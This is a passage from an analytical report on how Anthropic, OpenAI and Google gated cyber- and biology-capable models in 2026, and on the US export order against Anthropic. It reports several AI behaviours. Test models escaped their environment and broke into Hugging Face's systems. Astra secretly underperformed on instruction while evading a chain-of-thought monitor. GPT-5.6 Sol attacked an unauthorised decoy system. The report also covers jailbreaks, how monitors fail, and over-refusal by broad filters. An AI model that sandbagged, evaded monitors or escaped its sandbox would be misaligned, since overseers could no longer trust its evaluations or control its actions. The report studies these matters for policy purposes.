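| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires photo identification from individuals. A company whose own staff attack its systems to test them must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that it has a real security programme and a competent team, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with evidence such as a recent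 credit for discovering a published vulnerability.

These checks establish who the applicant is and how she claims to work, but an approved tester could still attack a system that no client had asked her to test. Anthropic keeps program members' conversations by default so it can look for such abuse. It also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage.

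Anthropic judges applications and reviews those for the Specialized tier with the US government. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, which may count against applicants in some countries. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

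When Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Published tiers and lists of evidence make that power more predictable than it was in April, but the company still holds it.

A security team can also benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run the model inside the scanning product Claude Security. Anthropic determines the task in such a product, so it has less need to guess the user's intentions.

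### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many low-risk dual-use requests fall into the margin, and so may a debugging question that happens to mention an attack.

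To illustrate the drawback with invented numbers, suppose users send 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are part of attacks. The classifier scores each request by how suspicious it looks. Anthropic chooses the threshold score at which blocking begins, and a lower threshold means a wider margin.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
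| Attack requests blocked, out of 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Attack requests missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 99 | 990 |
| Share of all blocked requests that were harmless | 52% | 91% |

With the wide margin, the classifier blocks eight more attack requests and 891 more harmless ones, or about 111 false positives for each additional attack request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the harms compare. Help with an ordinary scam might not do more damage than 111 interrupted debugging sessions, but an exploit for a hospital's network easily could, especially if Opus 4.8 can answer most of the interrupted questions.

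The wide margin looks even better if attackers try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, as with the narrow margin, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With the wide margin, the chance is 2% per attempt and 18% over ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and repeated blocks may draw attention to them, but the calculation shows how even a small miss rate adds up over repeated attempts.

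The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier may only unlock requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic put the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one behind the government's order, in this category. It still trained another classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that this would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often.

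### How much the safeguards interrupt

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average, based on early data. Because that average covers all users, a biologist might have seen a fallback to the weaker model in nearly every session, even if someone drafting contracts might never see one. The figure also doesn't show how many requests within an affected session went to the weaker model.

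Outside tests found much larger effects in some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That was the second-best result, but the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. This suggests that the safeguards blocked roughly four in ten questions. Because these were exam questions, the test measures how broad the filters were, not how dangerous the questions were.

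The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards affected about 15% of them. The fallback put Fable 5's overall result further below the 24.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

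The article concludes that nobody outside Anthropic can now measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This makes Anthropic's own test results harder to check, because outsiders need access to Mythos to find out what the underlying model can do in biology or hacking. Understanding AI judged the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model" and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

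### A scale for jailbreaks

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond, and a government may have to decide whether to intervene. They had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

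The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, give the same help | The output greatly speeds up even security experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
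| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting AI models. A jailbreak could therefore give expert hackers powerful help but be very difficult to use. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a rating of CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

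Assessors can use their judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix existed, or if someone could combine the jailbreak with another one. The rule prevents a developer from lowering the level after an embarrassing total, but the developer could still choose low scores in the first place.

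Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and attackers no longer need the model.

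This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it means that a jailbreak of any one model counts as less severe as more models gain the same dangerous ability. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, unlocking the same ability in Fable 5 gave attackers little that was new. That might not reassure a government concerned with the total amount of hacking.

Adding the scores also means that a public, easy and broadly useful trick that gives only slight help could get the same total as a secret technique that gives experts powerful help. The assessor can raise the level to correct this, but doesn't have to.

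The rating therefore depends heavily on who assesses the jailbreak, and the draft does not assign that job to anyone independent. Anthropic says it tested the jailbreak that led to the government's order and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. By that account, the jailbreak added no capability and would be rated CJS-0, yet officials had thought it serious enough to restrict both models. A shared scale would help Anthropic and the officials argue about the same facts. But someone would still have to decide which other models count as "widely available" and test them, and a developer whose product is at stake has an interest in the result.

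The score also commits Anthropic to very little. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to devastate banks or power grids, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promised to have a team watching for reports around the clock and to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but it did not say which levels count as significant. It set no deadlines for the lower levels and did not say when it would tell customers. No score obliges a government to act or to refrain from acting.

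### Biologists and the broadest block

In its earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it feared well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at practical scientific work.

One of its tests used adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This useful skill could also help someone trying to design a dangerous virus. The result falls far short of showing that the model could design one, because shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting.

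Honest and harmful work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as ordinary research. In September, WPLG's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that the company said it had stopped bad actors from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

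Anthropic knew that the launch classifier would frustrate doctors, students and scientists, but it estimated that waiting for a better one would delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a classifier trained on more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

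At launch, Anthropic had promised those researchers a separate route that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. So a "Mythos" model still has limits, and a vaccine researcher needs different permissions from a penetration tester. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported on 27 August that the first participants had enrolled in a programme the company was setting up with the US government. Everyone else in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models. The programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offered Mythos 5.1 to its members in September.

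While researchers wait, they go without a model that could help them develop drugs. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and had two outside organisations test the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply through the cyber or life-sciences programme.

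The safeguards interrupt users less often than they did in June. With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction came from the decision to permit vulnerability hunting, so the figure does not measure accuracy alone. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

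The two versions perform almost identically on most work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

The cheaper Opus models have caught up with earlier versions of Mythos. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now puts conservative cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 too.

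Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, although Anthropic has a newer Opus model, probably because a fallback has to be weak enough to be safe. As Mythos improves and the fallback models stay the same, the gap between what vetted and unvetted users can do in these fields grows.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next biology risk threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the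 decision but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold.

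## OpenAI's access tiers and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets people who pass identity checks use capabilities that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. The scheme started with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging and limiting severe risks. Paying customers could use the model for everyday programming, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted high-risk security work and delayed full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically on a large scale.

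OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be about to patch the code or attack it, so OpenAI decided to ask who the user was. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and a smaller invitation-only programme offered more permissive models. Some programmers had little choice about joining, because OpenAI's automated checks at first restricted whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a developer who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex in this way could regain it through the scheme, though OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to.

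### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to examine compiled programs. At first, OpenAI gave this model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, while the thousands of other members got its existing models with fewer refusals.

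OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner that would detect the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to that request, built the attack and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI relied on the checks it had made before granting access to establish that the user had permission to attack the website.

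The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. On 22 June, OpenAI released an updated version that gave the most trusted members a model both more permissive and better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now runs the scheme as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced that companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike could build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the security products they sell. These companies' customers benefit from the model but cannot use it directly. OpenAI had also made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union bodies within the previous month. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to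 Frontier AI* later described two tiers for approved defenders. Blue relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model OpenAI first released as a limited preview. Red added the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI has since added newer models to the tiers.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
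| Main uses | Secure programming, code review, patching | Assessing reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
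| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

### Getting in and being removed

An individual applicant for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks a government identity document. Members must log in with a physical security key, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Organisations describe their security capabilities and planned work, and an administrator must submit the application. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

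In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access. The age limit and the security key requirement fit that description, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI monitors members after it admits them. A fast classifier scans conversations for risky subjects and passes anything suspicious to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. If an account shows a worrying pattern, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, OpenAI may review it more closely, sometimes with human reviewers. OpenAI can then tighten the account's safeguards, or suspend or ban the account.

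Members can also lose access without doing anything suspicious. Someone who turns off the required account security must verify their identity again and reapply. In one case, OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed the people affected from Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest researcher who fails verification has almost nobody to appeal to.

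### Open application or chosen partners

Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* described OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's. This was largely true in April, when Anthropic had picked about 50 organisations, while OpenAI invited applications and argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Letting defenders apply for access reaches far more of them directly than Project Glasswing does, though fixes made through Glasswing also reach the partners' customers. Most of OpenAI's thousands of members had weaker permissions than Anthropic's partners did.

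A larger scheme gives impostors more chances to get in. Identity checks can't show what an applicant intends to do, and a security key doesn't stop a dishonest member from misusing the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic could examine 50 organisations much more closely, but each of them may have many employees, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A short list probably reduces the risk of impostors, but it doesn't reliably prevent unauthorised access.

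OpenAI's approach is fairer to small defenders than Project Glasswing. A freelance researcher or a clinic's only network engineer could apply to OpenAI for access in April but had no way to join Glasswing. But Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and individuals can't apply for Red even if penetration testing is their job. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups including local governments, community banks and nonprofits. This will help those that already have someone able to use the tools.

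The two companies' schemes have since become more alike. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos in October, and OpenAI now reserves its strongest cyber models for organisations it has approved individually. Both companies let many people apply for moderate permissions and grant the most dangerous permissions to a much smaller group that they choose.

### The August warning about Astra

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development.

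On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level above High. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

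- find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help
- devise and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It isolated test environments, encrypted the model's weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent (a model that takes actions by itself). OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August.

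On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days".

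### Evidence that Astra was "Critical"

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a full attack with each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. So OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In that test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

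OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours, going from an ordinary user account to full control.

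Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only two in detail and did not name the products. A stricter reader of the published evidence could have rated Astra just below Critical. OpenAI was probably still right to choose the higher rating, because tests show only the least a model can do, and too low a rating could leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

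### Who decided the safeguards were sufficient

The Critical rating required OpenAI to protect Astra during development as well as before release. It did not prohibit release, but OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that depends heavily on judgement.

OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and sold the model. It could change the rules as well, and on 18 August, while Astra's rating was still undecided, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, though its stated aim was to extend the safeguards.

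Outsiders could check parts of the decision. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new techniques that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The UK's AISI also tested Astra but had limited time. The public got only a summary of the safeguards report, because OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers of the system card unable to judge whether the leadership made the right decision.

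### What the public version refuses

The version of Astra on general sale will review code for security problems and write patches. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, the small working attacks that show a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals. For simulated attacks on a company's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

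However, most Blue members cannot use Astra in this way. They currently get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also has Red, and OpenAI directs the others to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working to change this.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long jobs unrelated to security. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, saying the same abilities would make attackers more effective if the company released them without enough protection.

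### The case against a broad release

Campus Technology pointed out that OpenAI was selling a model it believed could break into hardened systems by itself, while admitting that the model could sometimes evade one of the methods OpenAI uses to monitor it. In that method, OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, for signs that it is about to do something its user did not authorise.

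In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

This is a problem for the threshold system, which relies on models performing as well as they can in tests. Secret underperformance could not have hidden Astra's cyber ability, since OpenAI had already given that ability the highest rating. But OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology partly because it scored too low on four tests. OpenAI has not shown that Astra underperforms without being instructed to, but its experiment makes low scores less reassuring.

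OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when researchers told it to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare the two models, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking tasks alongside a honeypot, a decoy system they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, targeted the decoy in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Monitors did better when they saw a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In a separate experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a honeypot, and these monitors caught every successful attack.

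The honeypot result is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that although Astra had not failed its tests, this did not establish that it would be reliable in other settings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need stronger ways to monitor such models.

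Criminals are a separate risk, and OpenAI's case is stronger here. Even before classifiers checked its answers, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a broad release gives attackers unlimited time to look for a combination that gets past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. OpenAI could have sold GPT-6 Sol, which it rated only High, to the public and kept Astra for vetted users. That would have been safer, but everyone else would have been denied the stronger model for work unrelated to hacking.

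### Google's Gemini 4 Carbon

Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users in October 2026. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* had already announced the Fairwind Program, which would give a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners early access to advanced Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, should have time to strengthen their systems "before new threats arrive".

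Anthropic made the same head-start argument for Mythos Preview. Google made it for the programme in general, not for Carbon specifically. That argument may explain why Google restricted Carbon, but companies also limit new models to save computing power or to find faults before a wider launch.

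## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in public use. A finding from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the order. It had reached senior officials only the day before.

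### How the finding reached the government

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 the week it was released and found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as a researcher who finds a software flaw would tell the vendor.

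On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

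It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them.

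Some officials were already suspicious of Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, it quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding therefore seems to have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

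### What Anthropic heard on 12 June

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Anthropic already knew about the flaw from Amazon, but said it did not know the government considered it a national security threat.

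Anthropic did not withdraw the models by the deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, called the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details of that concern, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

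By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals affected everyone

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Boston would usually count, but not if she had a green card. Anthropic already barred users in China and could have blocked other countries, but a user's location does not reveal their nationality or immigration status. To comply with the order and keep Fable 5 running, Anthropic would have needed to check documents for hundreds of millions of people. It had no reliable way to do this, and the order took effect immediately.

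Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had approved. But those organisations employ foreign nationals, as does Anthropic itself. The company left its older models running because the order did not cover them.

Lutnick seems to have understood what the order would do. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. If so, the government used a law about foreign access to take a product away from Americans, which makes the order's legal basis harder to defend.

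### The two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic's side disputed almost all of this.

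| Point in dispute | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave users | Dangerous cyber abilities that the safeguards were meant to block | Help with routine defensive work |
| What the government asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Withdraw the model within 90 minutes |
| How Anthropic responded | It dismissed the concern and refused to act | It never refused to fix anything |
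| Whether its leaders were available | The company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They also agree that, before sending the letter, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down, and that Anthropic left it up.

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. The other five were GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from models on sale.

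Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Moussouris told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her, and its post did not identify the vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the company's comparison. Still, Anthropic has offered more evidence than officials have made public. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but it has not released the results. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

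Officials may have been worried about what later bypasses of Fable 5 could unlock, which Anthropic's comparison did not measure. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level set by Mythos. On that view, a bypass matters more in Fable 5 than in Haiku 4.5 because Fable 5's safeguards restrict a much more dangerous model. A technique that unlocks something harmless today might lead to one that unlocks more. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities gives this worry some support. But officials have published no evidence that Amazon's technique could unlock those abilities.

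Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two theories of control. Anthropic's argument depends on incremental risk, meaning what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has. The alternative is to control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever other tools are available. Hoefer takes the second theory seriously because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and proof that the ability is new may come too late. The second theory is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do. Its drawback is breadth, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

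### The legal theory

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can usually check a published list to see whether they need a licence, but neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was on it.

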